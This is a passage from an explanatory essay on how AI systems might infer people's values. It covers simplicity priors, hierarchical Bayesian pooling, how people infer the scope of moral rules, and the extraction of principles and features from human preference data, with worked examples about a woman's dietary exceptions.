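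With data from enough people, researchers can separate random error from systematic exceptions more directly. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, 2019) used part of the Moral Machine data set, a public collection of about forty million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. It compared a simple model of moral judgement with a flexible machine-learning model, whose predictions, in a data set this large, can be closer to the underlying pattern than the individual answers are. The comparison was meant to find predictable cases that the simple model got wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, a related case study from 2019, added six principles to a simple model, covering contrasts such as humans against animals and old against young. This raised the model's accuracy to 77.1 per cent, nearly as high as a neural network's.

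This method would help show whether the family meals are random slips. If people who refuse veal in restaurants regularly eat it at their parents' table, the woman's three exceptions are part of a pattern. But the pattern could still be a bias. One pattern that Agrawal identified and then confirmed independently was that people dehumanise criminals. People's answers show this reliably, and many of them might be ashamed to learn that they do it.

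### How far a general preference reaches

A list of 40 verdicts gives no guidance on case 41. A general preference has the opposite problem, since it covers every future case, including those that neither the woman nor the assistant's designers had in mind. "Avoid what makes animals suffer" might mean that she does not want people to harm animals, or that she wants less animal suffering, whatever the cause. On the second reading, a sufficiently capable AI system acting for her would have a reason to keep foxes away from rabbits. Her verdicts only concern what people eat, wear or do to animals, so both readings fit all of them.

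Simplicity tends to favour the wider version. Suppose that restricting the preference to suffering caused by people takes six more bits and does not correct any of the 40 verdicts. The wider version is then favoured by 64 to 1. Now suppose we ask her about foxes and she says to leave them alone. This answer is an exception to the wider version. If there were no exceptions before, recording it adds about 5.4 bits, slightly less than the six bits the restriction takes. A second such answer, perhaps about owls, brings the total to about 9.8 bits and puts the restricted version ahead. However, a record of everyday choices may never include such an answer.

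Which version is shorter also depends on the language used. "Cruelty" normally implies that somebody is being cruel. If the vocabulary has a short term for cruelty but none for suffering in general, the restricted version could be the shorter one. The choice of vocabulary would then determine whether the assistant leaves the foxes alone.

The tendency towards wide rules gets much worse if the learner sees only one kind of verdict. A shop's records, for example, show what a customer bought but not what she considered and rejected. In *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025) compared their method of learning rules from examples with an earlier one that minimizes the size of a rule plus the number of examples it gets wrong. When every example is positive, the earlier method's best rule is that everything qualifies, since that rule is as short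 as possible and makes no errors. For the shop's customer, the rule would be that she is willing to buy anything.

Their remedy is to count the bits needed to pick out the examples from everything a rule permits, so that broader rules score worse. If a shop stocks 1,000 items and a customer has bought ten different ones, stating which ten takes about 78 bits. If a rule permits only 100 of the items and all her purchases are among them, it takes about 44 bits. The narrower rule therefore saves 34 bits, enough for a fairly detailed statement of what it excludes. On data sets with only positive examples, an approximate version of this method was on average 9.2 percentage points more accurate than the earlier one, and with only negative examples it was 25.9 points more accurate. On the standard data sets, which were mostly balanced or moderately large, the researchers found no significant difference.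 The method assumes that examples come at random from whatever the rule permits. A customer's purchases also depend on price, habit and what is at eye level, so the 34 bits would overstate the evidence that she objects to the 900 excluded items.

An exception may also show that a rule has been applied too broadly. *What is Normal, What is Strange, and What is Missing in a Knowledge Graph*, published in 2020, uses the same kind of code as Quinlan and Rivest to summarise a database of facts. One of its rules links books to the fictional families in them, and the linguistics book *Syntactic Structures* is an exception because it isn't fiction. A better rule would cover only novels and stories. It would be wrong to call the exception an error in the data or to posit a separate principle for that one book. The woman's objection to protecting rabbits from foxes could be an exception of this kind.

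Armstrong calls the general problem concept extrapolation and discusses it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The aim is to extend a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which a system learned it. The concept of mass, for example, needs extending once we learn that the world follows special relativity. Further experiments can help to choose between extensions of mass, but in the case of animal suffering, the woman may never have formed a view about foxes, so there may be no existing answer for the assistant to find. Armstrong's research agenda groups a person's similar preferences before extending them to new situations, and the question of how far to extend them arises there too.

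### Choosing a question that separates the candidates

A well-chosen question can reveal more about a person's preferences than a longer record of familiar cases. Suppose the assistant asks the woman about the veal at the wedding. She will very probably accept it if she has two general preferences and decline it if she has one. The assistant can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each description based on her answer.

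| Candidate | Before asking | If she accepts the veal | If she declines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two general preferences | 63% | 89% | 5% |
| One general preference with exceptions | 26% | 4% | 78% |
| List | 10% | 7% | 17% |

Asking whether she would order veal in a restaurant with colleagues would tell the assistant less. Under both descriptions with general preferences, she would probably decline. If she does, the probability of the description with two general preferences rises to 68 per cent and that of the description with one stays at 26, so the answer hardly helps to choose between them. The assistant can compare questions before asking them by calculating how much each is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the candidates. The expected reduction is about 0.56 bits for the wedding question, nearly five times the 0.12 or so for the restaurant question. Her answer to the wedding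 question also tells the assistant what to put on the form.

The best question depends on which candidates remain. If she accepts the veal, the assistant might next ask about her grandmother's fur coat, to distinguish a preference for eating with her family from a preference for following family customs in general. A question about foxes would distinguish between the two versions of her concern for animals.

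If she lapses in a regular way, asking what she would eat cannot distinguish her lapses from her values. Someone who always gives in at her parents' table and someone who is glad to eat there will give the same answers about every future family meal, so the answers will not change the relative odds of the two readings. Instead, the assistant could ask whether she would like help refusing the goose next Christmas.

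## Hierarchical models that learn how much to group

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates a general preference, the particular preferences, and how closely the particular ones follow the general one. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the estimate of each preference depends partly on evidence about the others. Since the model doesn't require a choice between the general preference and the particular ones, it avoids the sudden jump between two family meals and three.

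Suppose the woman scores her objection to various animal products, with higher numbers for stronger objections, and let θ_i be her actual objection to product i. The simplest model assumes that

θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²),

meaning that her objections follow a bell curve with average μ and variance τ². The average stands for the general preference, and the variance measures how far the particular objections stray from it. Her answers also vary from day to day, so the model treats each answer as θ_i plus noise with variance σ². If she scores product i on n occasions and her answers average ȳ_i, the best estimate of θ_i is

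w·ȳ_i + (1 − w)·μ, where w = (n/σ²) / (n/σ² + 1/τ²).

The estimate gives weight w to her answers about that product and weight 1 − w to the general preference. Suppose her average objection is 6, but her four answers about honey (n = 4) average 2. If σ² = 4, the estimate for honey depends on τ² as follows.

| τ² | Weight on her answers about honey | Estimated objection to honey |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
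| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

If τ² is zero, the weight is zero and the model has one general preference with no exceptions. As τ² grows, the weight approaches one and the model becomes a list. We can also write the weight as n/(n + σ²/τ²), so the general preference counts for as much as σ²/τ² answers. In the first row, σ²/τ² is 16, so the general preference outweighs the four answers she gave. If she had given 100 answers about honey, the weight on them would be 0.86.

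τ² can be estimated from the data rather than chosen in advance. The variance of her average scores across products should be τ² + σ²/n, and here σ²/n is 1. If the observed variance is 1.25, then τ² is about 0.25, and if it is 10, then τ² is about 9. This estimate is rough when there are few products. The standard error of the observed variance is about 70 per cent of the variance with five products, and still about 23 per cent with 40. A fully Bayesian method therefore averages over a range of values for τ².

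Like a short rule, μ can summarise her objections without being her reason for any of them.

### Learning at the upper level

Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, studied how a learner can acquire general knowledge and particular knowledge at the same time. They used an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which someone draws black and white marbles from a stack of bags. Their model has a share of black marbles for each bag, an average share β across all the bags, and a number α for how far the bags resemble that average. When α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour. After n draws from a bag, k of them black, the chance that the next marble is black is

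(k + αβ) / (n + α).

Here α acts as a number of imaginary marbles, much as σ²/τ² acted as a number of imaginary answers.

In one simulation, the model received 20 marbles from each of 20 bags. Ten bags were all black and ten were all white. It then received one black marble from a new bag and estimated that 99 per cent of that bag was black. For comparison, Kemp and colleagues fixed α at 1 and β at 0.5, so that the model could learn only about individual bags. This version estimated 75 per cent, which is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1), and would have done so whatever the other bags contained.

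We can treat the woman's family meals in the same way, with each kind of occasion as a bag and eating meat as a black marble. Suppose β is 0.1 and α is 2. The chance that she eats the veal at the wedding is then 10 per cent with no family meals on record, 40 per cent after one, 55 after two and 64 after three. No single meal creates or removes a family preference. But the forecast after three meals would be 94 per cent if α were 0.2 and 22 per cent if α were 20. Her behaviour on other kinds of occasion would help us estimate α.

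Kemp and colleagues divided 64 marble draws evenly among different numbers of single-coloured bags. Their model inferred most strongly that bags in general are uniform when it had two draws from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 marbles from each of two bags gave strong evidence about those two but little about the rest. Drawing one marble from each of 64 bags gave no evidence about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match. To learn whether someone's preferences follow general patterns, a value learner should probably ask two questions about each of many subjects before asking thirty about any of them.

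There is some evidence that children learn in this way. In a 2002 experiment that Kemp and colleagues modelled, 17-month-olds spent eight weeks playing with two objects from each of four invented categories. Objects in the same category had the same name and shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The children then saw an object from a new category and, given three choices for another member, picked the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time. The model shows the same general pattern, but it does less well on a second group of children, who had the same training without the names. They did not extend the pattern to new categories, although the model predicts that they should have if they understood which objects belonged together.

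A second version of the model also learns which categories to group. It assigns categories to kinds one at a time, and a new category is more likely to join a kind that already has many members. For example, if one kind has seven members and another has two, the tenth category has a 74 per cent chance of joining the first, a 21 per cent chance of joining the second and a 5 per cent chance of starting a third. The model then revises these starting probabilities using the data. Given two examples from each of four categories, it correctly separated solid objects, whose categories share a shape, from substances, whose categories share a material.

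### A penalty that nobody adds

The rule for starting new kinds builds in a preference for simplicity, but hierarchical models, like Bayesian models generally, penalise needless complexity even without such a rule. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible records must add up to one. A flexible hypothesis spreads probability over more records, so it assigns less to each.

Suppose the woman considers eight foods and eight items of clothing and refuses 12 of the 16. We compare the hypothesis that she has a single refusal rate with the hypothesis that she has separate rates for food and clothing. Under both, every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. To score a hypothesis, we average the probability of her answers over all the rates it allows. For one rate and a particular sequence of n answers with k refusals, this average is 1/((n + 1)·C(n, k)).

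| Her refusals | One rate | Two rates | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 foods, 6 of 8 clothes | 1 in 30,940 | 1 in 63,504 | One rate, by 2.1 to 1 |
| 8 of 8 foods, 4 of 8 clothes | 1 in 30,940 | 1 in 5,670 | Two rates, by 5.5 to 1 |

In the first row, both hypotheses fit the record equally well if every rate is set to 75 per cent. The hypothesis with two rates is still less well supported, because it assigns much of its probability to lopsided records like the one in the second row. It is better supported when such a record occurs.

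Taking the negative logarithm of the average gives log₂(n + 1) + log₂ C(n, k) bits, which is exactly the number Quinlan and Rivest's code uses for exceptions. The two approaches therefore share a weakness, because the penalty depends on treating all rates as equally likely. If the prior for the second hypothesis had favored rates that were close together, that hypothesis would have lost by less in the first row.

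Adding a level can also make a model's assumptions simpler to state. Kemp and colleagues point out that a model with no upper level could make the same predictions about the marbles, but only with a very complicated prior over all the bags together. Simple priors on α and β produce that prior indirectly. A general level can therefore shorten the description of what a learner expects, even if the list of particular preferences stays just as long.

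### How people infer the scope of a rule

Someone who learns a rule from examples also has to work out what it covers. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that people do this partly by the size principle: examples drawn at random from what a rule covers favour the narrower of two rules that fit them. Sharma and colleagues' remedy for the shop's records works the same way. In a talk on the same work, *Rational learners and moral rules*, Nichols (2015) credits the principle to research on how children learn words.

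Suppose a wide rule forbids ten ways of causing damage and ten ways of letting it happen, while a narrow rule forbids only the ten ways of causing it. The narrow rule forbids half as many things, so any one way of causing damage is twice as likely to come up under it, and one example favours it by 2 to 1. Five such examples favour it by 32 to 1, because under the wide rule we would expect to have seen somebody in trouble for letting damage happen.

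*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the study, describes the experiments, in which participants saw examples of people breaking a rule and then judged new cases. When all the examples showed someone's action causing an outcome, participants applied the rule to other actions and other outcomes. They extended it to omissions, such as failing to prevent an outcome, only when the examples included omissions.

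In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that participants inferred the narrower rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone doesn't seem to explain this, since one example gives only 2-to-1 odds in the case above. Participants may have expected a narrow rule from the start. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this expectation is learned rather than innate, because most of the rules people come across forbid acts and not omissions. In three studies, they found that the rules participants had already learned shifted what they expected of a new one. This is learning at the upper level of the hierarchy, with rules in place of bags.

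Participants in *Unspoken Rules* (2018) also drew conclusions about cases that no rule mentioned. Those who learned prohibitions inferred that everything else was allowed, and those who learned permissions inferred that everything else was forbidden. Those who saw one rule of each kind tended to infer that other actions were allowed, though less so if the action might do harm. So even a bare list of verdicts can guide people in a new case if they assume that somebody chose the entries to teach them something.

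An AI assistant can't always make that assumption. If the woman volunteers examples of what she objects to and never mentions foxes hunting rabbits, that is some evidence that she doesn't mind it. But if the assistant chose all the questions and never asked about foxes, it can't infer anything about her views from their absence.

*Learning social rules* raises another objection. It may be sensible to extend an arbitrary rule no further than the examples, but people can also ask what a moral rule is for, and then widen or narrow it to serve that purpose better. For example, a rule that lets only men vote looks arbitrary once someone asks why anybody should have the vote. A learner that matches the scope of its examples would reproduce that rule, including the restriction to men, which people might reject if they thought about it.

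### A person's values and a group's

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) applies a hierarchical model to how people weigh one another's welfare. The lowest level consists of choices, such as giving something up so that someone else gains more, or deciding which of two people receives something. The next level consists of the weights each person gives to six principles: concern for oneself, kin, one's own group, everybody, people with whom one has a reciprocal relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. Above that are the average weights in each group, which represent its norms.

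For two different people i and j, the value that i places on j's welfare, relative to other people's, is

v_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_ip · f_p(i, j),

where f_p(i, j) is 1 if principle p applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't, and w_ip is i's weight on that principle. The term φ_ij covers any attachment that the principles do not explain. It is the model's version of an exception. In a society of 20 people, a learner without principles would need a separate value for each of 380 ordered pairs. With principles it needs 120 weights, and it can predict how someone will treat a newly discovered cousin as soon as it knows the weight on kin.

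In the simulations, a learner watched 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, most of them by its own kin and group. No two decisions involved the same stakes. The learner quickly inferred the weights of the people it saw often but remained quite uncertain about the other group. It also found the wider cooperative community quickly, but was slower to identify reciprocal relationships between individuals and made more mistakes about them.

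All the results in the paper are simulations, including those on how a society's morals change. In one of these, a quarter of each generation formed a new attachment to somebody at random, and concern for people in general came to dominate after three generations. When people instead formed attachments to those they met often, the change took about ten generations. The same equations generated the choices and interpreted them, so the learner's success at inferring weights shows only that the inference can work if people resemble the model. The learner inferred each group's average weights, but Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fixed how much individuals vary around them, so this model does not learn how tightly to group people.

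Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to human judgements in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, using the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars. They report that a limited number of answers can usefully describe both one person's values and a group's.

Recent work extends different parts of this method. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that learning a prior helps because pooling information across settings gives a learner more evidence about a general pattern than any one setting could. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) concerns the lowest level. Any model that predicts choices from a person's characteristics can be run in reverse to infer those characteristics from choices, and the paper proposes doing this for reciprocity, concern about one's image, and the rate at which preferences drift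 over a relationship. Drift matters for pooling because a model that assumes fixed preferences will treat a change of mind as noise.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) groups situations instead of people. In an online survey, 101 participants judged actions in 300 scenarios, choosing blame, neutral or support. The method puts scenarios into the same moral context if their distributions of verdicts are similar, which preserves disagreement that an average would hide. The grouping depends on two thresholds, which the researchers chose by a search. The best values, 0.12 and 0.03, recovered all five of the patterns used as a standard, but they lay in a narrow region. A method this sensitive to its settings might group a new set of judgements quite differently.

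### Where pooling goes wrong

Someone still has to decide which groupings are possible. In the second model of Kemp and colleagues, the data determine the number of kinds, but each category belongs to exactly one. The Christmas goose is both an animal product and part of a family meal, but this model can't group it with both the veal and the birthday cake. Although Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues let several principles apply to the same pair of people, they supply the six principles and assume that the learner already knows who is kin and who belongs to which group. They warn that a machine with too little built-in structure would learn slowly and generalise badly, while one with too much could miss much of the diversity in people's moral views. Adding levels doesn't remove this choice, because any such model needs a prior at the top and an account of how each level generates the one below,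 as Kemp and colleagues acknowledge.

Even with the right groups, pooling can erase a preference that is rare but real. Suppose the woman scores how much she cares about household customs, with four answers for each and σ² = 4 as before. Most of the customs matter little to her, and their scores centre on 1 with a true variance of 0.25. But she lights a candle every year on her late father's birthday, and her answers about this custom average 9. With τ² = 0.25, the model estimates her attachment to it at only 2.6. She would have to answer the question 112 times before the estimate reached 8.

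Learning τ² from the data helps, because the candle adds to the variance. With 20 customs in the record, the estimated τ² rises to about 3.4 and the estimate for the candle to about 7.3. With 200 customs, the candle affects the overall variance less and its estimate falls to about 3.9, even though the additional 180 customs are trivial and she has said nothing new about her father. A system that learns a lot about someone's ordinary habits could therefore become worse at recognising the custom that matters most to her.

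Pooling usually reduces the average error across a person's preferences but increases the error on unusual ones. A common remedy is to replace the bell curve with a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values. The model can then leave the candle near 9 while pooling the other customs. But it will also treat some careless or mistaken answers as real preferences, so the modeller has to judge beforehand how often a surprising answer is likely to be sincere.

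A model that pools individuals within a group will likewise describe a member with unusual values as more typical than she is, especially when there is data on few of her choices. The simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't show how serious this would be, because their society had two groups of equal size with similar values. They also leave open whether a minority's values would survive or disappear into the majority's after a few generations.

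## General principles extracted from feedback on language models

The comparisons used in reinforcement learning from human feedback record a request, two answers and a person's choice between them, but usually not the reason. Developers use thousands of them to train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer x a score r(x). The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

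P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β fixed at 1. If A scores one point higher than the other option, it has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points raises that to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, but its general preferences are spread over too many parameters for anyone to simply read them. Several methods therefore try to replace the comparisons with a few statements or dimensions that people can inspect. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on three datasets with six language models, lists of 30 principles reproduced about 65 per cent of unseen choices, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

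### Inverse Constitutional AI

These tests build on a method introduced in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In constitutional AI, developers write a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgements and looks for a constitution that reproduces them.

For each comparison, a language model proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these rules are nearly identical, so the algorithm turns each one into an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), clusters the embeddings, and keeps one random rule from each cluster. The language model then applies every remaining rule to every comparison and either votes for one answer or marks the rule as irrelevant. The algorithm drops rules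 that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons and rules that do not help to reproduce the choices. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n as the constitution. A language model then uses the constitution to predict the original choices.

The table gives the percentage of choices that each approach reproduced. The constitutions had five principles.

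| Data | Constitution | Same language model, no constitution | Reward model tuned on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 comparisons made from three arbitrary rules | 87 | 38 | 100 |
| AlpacaEval | 68 | 73 | 69 |
| AlpacaEval with every choice reversed | 66 | 27 | 38 |

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on arbitrary rules, including preferring cats to dogs and green to blue, and scored it on the same 30 comparisons it had learned from. On AlpacaEval, a collection of answers that human annotators compared, it learned from 65 comparisons and was tested on 65 new ones. When the researchers used 324 of each in the reversed version, the model scored 61 per cent with the constitution and 34 per cent without it.

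On the ordinary AlpacaEval data, the constitution made the language model slightly worse. The model could already predict well which answers people like, and the five principles probably made it rely less on everything else it had learned. On the reversed data, the constitution helped a great deal, but reversing the unaided model's choices scored higher, at 72 per cent compared with 66. The instruction "Pick the worse answer" is also much shorter than five principles, though only because the model has already learned in detail what makes an answer good.

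### What sets the number of principles

Findeis and colleagues describe their method as compression. It searches for the constitution of at most n principles that best agrees with the recorded choices, and the researchers set n by hand. The method therefore limits the number of principles but does not minimise description length in bits. On data made from three rules, a constitution with one principle reproduced 52 per cent of the choices, one with three reproduced 75 per cent, one with five 87 per cent and one with ten 90 per cent. The researchers chose five because further principles added little.

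Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles after plotting accuracy against the number used. Accuracy improved little beyond 20 or 30. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models, it fell because weak principles began to outvote better ones.

A description-length penalty would be much stricter. A majority vote among 30 of their principles reproduced about 70 per cent of the choices used to select them. That accuracy would save 1 − H(0.3), or about 0.12 bits, per comparison, and about 95 bits across the 800 comparisons in their larger training sets. This leaves roughly three bits for each principle, too few to encode a single word. If each principle took 20 bits, like the rule about animal suffering, the principles would shorten the overall description only after about 5,000 comparisons. Some collections are large enough, such as the Chatbot Arena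 data that Findeis and colleagues drew on, which contains 33,000 choices.

For individual users the saving is smaller still. Findeis and colleagues also wrote personal constitutions of three principles for two Chatbot Arena users, who had made 12 and 9 choices. Agreement with those choices rose from 83 to 93 per cent for the first user and from 89 to 94 per cent for the second. That is about one more choice matched for the first and, averaged over six runs, half a choice for the second. Listing the exceptions would take far fewer bits than stating the principles.

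### From a list of principles to a decision

In the woman's case, the 12 bits for the family preference included the instruction that it comes first in a conflict. Without that instruction, a list of her two general preferences would not settle what to order at the wedding. Clifford and colleagues argue that extracted constitutions generally have this gap. Something outside the list, usually the language model reading it, determines what happens when principles conflict.

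To measure how much this matters, the researchers kept the principles fixed and changed how they were combined. A language model that read the constitution reproduced 64.5 per cent of new choices, and a simple majority vote among the principles reproduced 60.7 per cent. The two methods gave the same answer only 73 per cent of the time. The researchers then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and asking a language model to rewrite borderline ones using cases they got right and wrong. This raised the majority vote to 64.6 per cent, close to the language model's 65.5, and the two methods now agreed 78 per cent of the time. Some of the language model's earlier advantage had apparently come from applying its own background preferences where the principles were vague.

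The rule for combining principles also has a length, which depends heavily on the format. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to carry out a majority vote among an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles, that is at least 16,384 endpoints, while a tree that follows a fixed order of priority needs only 59. A learner that prefers small trees will therefore favor accounts in which one value overrides another over those in which many weak considerations add up, regardless of which describes the person better.

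The wording of a principle does not fully determine how a language model interprets it. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a comparison, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72 per cent of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5 per cent of the time. Different models also extracted different principles from the same data. One such dataset is PRISM, a set of conversations in which people from many countries rated answers from 21 language models. One model's principles for PRISM concerned relationships and understanding the user's concern, while another's concerned cleaning steps and managing cash flow. The two sets of principles reproduced 65.7 and 66.0 per cent of new choices, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either.

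### Finding features instead of writing rules

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compute an embedding of each answer in a pair and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate significantly with the feature. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the difference in length constant.

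Across seven datasets, predictions from these features had an average AUC of 0.672, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model with three billion parameters scored 0.766, so the features captured about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same kind of autoencoder, reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets.

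The limit of four active features works somewhat like a sparsity penalty, but again nobody measures description length in bits. Movva and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 features. Going above 32 did not improve the predictions, and a smaller share of the features were distinct and easy to describe. They call the choice of number a judgement call, since a larger set still contains more distinct features in total. On one dataset, 24 of 32 features were distinct, compared with 72 of 128. The number of features that gives the best predictions can therefore differ from the number that gives the fullest description of people.

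They also compared their features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, taking ten of each on five datasets. Of the 50 features, 43 were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The features tended to be more specific than the principles. When the researchers put both into one regression, 34 features and 21 principles remained significant, so each method found something the other missed.

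### A few components shared by many people

People who compare answers do not all want the same thing. One way to allow for this is to give everyone the same few reward components but different weights on them. Person u's score for answer x is then

r_u(x) = w_u1·φ_1(x) + w_u2·φ_2(x) + … + w_uK·φ_K(x),

where φ_1 to φ_K are the shared components. This resembles the value systems of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, except that the algorithm learns the components without a list of labels. The saving can be large. Scores from 1,000 people for 10,000 answers would fill a table with 10 million entries. With five components, the model needs 50,000 numbers for the answers and 5,000 for the people, and a new person adds only five. Such a model is called low-rank, because the rank of the table, the number of independent patterns in it, is at most K. The designer normally sets K in advance, perhaps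 after testing several values on held-out choices.

Recent systems share components in more complicated ways. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves a large network unchanged and trains a small correction to it. Each person gets their own correction, part of which is common to everybody. *MoF* (2026) has shared "facet heads" and a router that estimates each user's weights on them. The router receives the user's history but not the current request, so that the weights reflect lasting preferences.

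If the shared components cover only, say, brevity, warmth and formality, no set of weights can represent someone who mainly cares whether an answer respects her religion, and more data from her won't help unless the model learns a new component. Partial pooling avoids this problem because the woman's own answers about her father's candle would eventually outweigh the average in the hierarchical model. The shared-adaptation paper proves that its method is near-optimal only up to an error term that depends on how diverse the users' preferences are.

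The benefit of modelling individuals also depends on how much each person has said. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers 1,396 people in PRISM, who had a median of six conversations each. People differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but six conversations were too few to estimate those differences well. The most useful personal information improved predictions of new choices by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone together.

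### What happens to minority preferences

On one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, answers in paragraphs did much worse than answers with bullet points, but they estimate that 18 per cent of the annotators preferred paragraphs. Suppose 100 people each compare an answer in paragraphs with one in bullet points, and 18 choose the paragraphs. A rule in favour of paragraphs would get 18 choices right and 82 wrong. Inverse Constitutional AI would discard this rule because its net score is −64, and could keep the opposite rule. The resulting constitution would predict 82 per cent of the choices correctly but would be wrong about all 18 people who chose paragraphs.

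Preferences about uncommon subjects are also harder to capture, because the default filter drops any rule that applies to fewer than 10 per cent of the comparisons. It might drop a principle about how to talk to the bereaved even if the principle were correct every time it applied.

One remedy is to write a separate constitution for each group. Findeis and colleagues did this for two groups of PRISM participants born in different regions. One group seemed to want concise answers and the other more detail. The first group's constitution reproduced 77 per cent of that group's choices but only 38 per cent of the other's, which is worse than guessing. They had picked comparisons in which the groups were known to have unusual tastes, and had too few to keep any for testing, so the 77 per cent measures fit rather than prediction. Someone also has to decide which groups to separate, and separate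 constitutions don't help a person who disagrees with her own group.

Movva and colleagues instead adjusted the weight on paragraphs for each annotator, starting from the average across all annotators. After 16 conversations per person, this improved the AUC on new choices by up to 1.1 per cent. Readable features let developers personalise the format of answers without personalising, for example, political content.

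### Predicting choices and endorsing principles

On the dataset where most annotators preferred bullet points, an answer that emphasised environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism seemed an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A system that learned a general rule against the subject might mark down environmental information even when someone wanted it.

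The problem arises partly because answers differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) proposes expressing a preference model's inferences in ordinary language and editing them in that form. In principle, someone could then correct the inference about sustainability directly.

Length is a harder case. Chen and colleagues had survey data on how much seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, mattered to each participant. The survey did not ask about length. But among answers to the same request, each standard deviation of added length was associated with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, the strongest association of any feature they measured. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative. They may have been rewarding length itself, or treating it as a sign of something else they cared about.

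The wording of a principle can hide this difference. In a test for biases, Findeis and colleagues found that a rule favouring answers that are "overly lengthy" and lack brevity matched 57.7 per cent of the PRISM choices to which it applied. Hardly anyone would endorse that rule, but many people would endorse one favouring informative answers, which could select the same answer in most comparisons. The unflattering wording may arise because one of the method's standard prompts asks for rules that select bad answers. Findeis and colleagues warn that their method cannot show that annotators used a principle, because quite different constitutions can fit the same choices.

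Some evidence connects the extracted features with people's own explanations. For some of the choices, Movva and colleagues had people's written explanations, which were not used as input to their method. A language model judged that 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33 per cent for features picked at random from the inactive ones. This is encouraging, but people are not always good at explaining their choices, and they can give a reason without approving of it.

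Asking people to judge the principles is more direct. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared principles from Inverse Constitutional AI with principles grounded in people's reasons and values. When participants saw the principles one at a time, they showed no statistically significant preference for either kind. If people find both kinds about equally acceptable, their approval is weak evidence of which principles explain their choices.

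People's approval of a principle may also be superficial. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) cites Converse (1964), who found that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. Most people agree that an AI should "be helpful" or "respect autonomy", perhaps without having thought about what either requires. The paper suggests checking whether people endorse a principle consistently when it is worded in different ways.

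Developers may also reject a principle that predicts choices well. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even when the model had correctly refused a toxic request. They reversed the choices in 1,000 of the clearest cases and trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9 to 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, and its general performance did not decline. The researchers used their own standard of safety and did not ask the users whether they would rather have voted differently.

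## How preferences about preferences enter the synthesis

A reward model fitted to people's votes does not use their meta-preferences, such as whether they would rather have voted differently. Stuart Armstrong's research agenda of June 2019 does use them. It describes how an AI system could collect a person's preferences, group and generalise them, and add them up into one utility function, with her meta-preferences changing how much each preference counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), a podcast episode about the agenda, presents it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The system does most of the inferring, but people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis.

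### From partial preferences to one utility function

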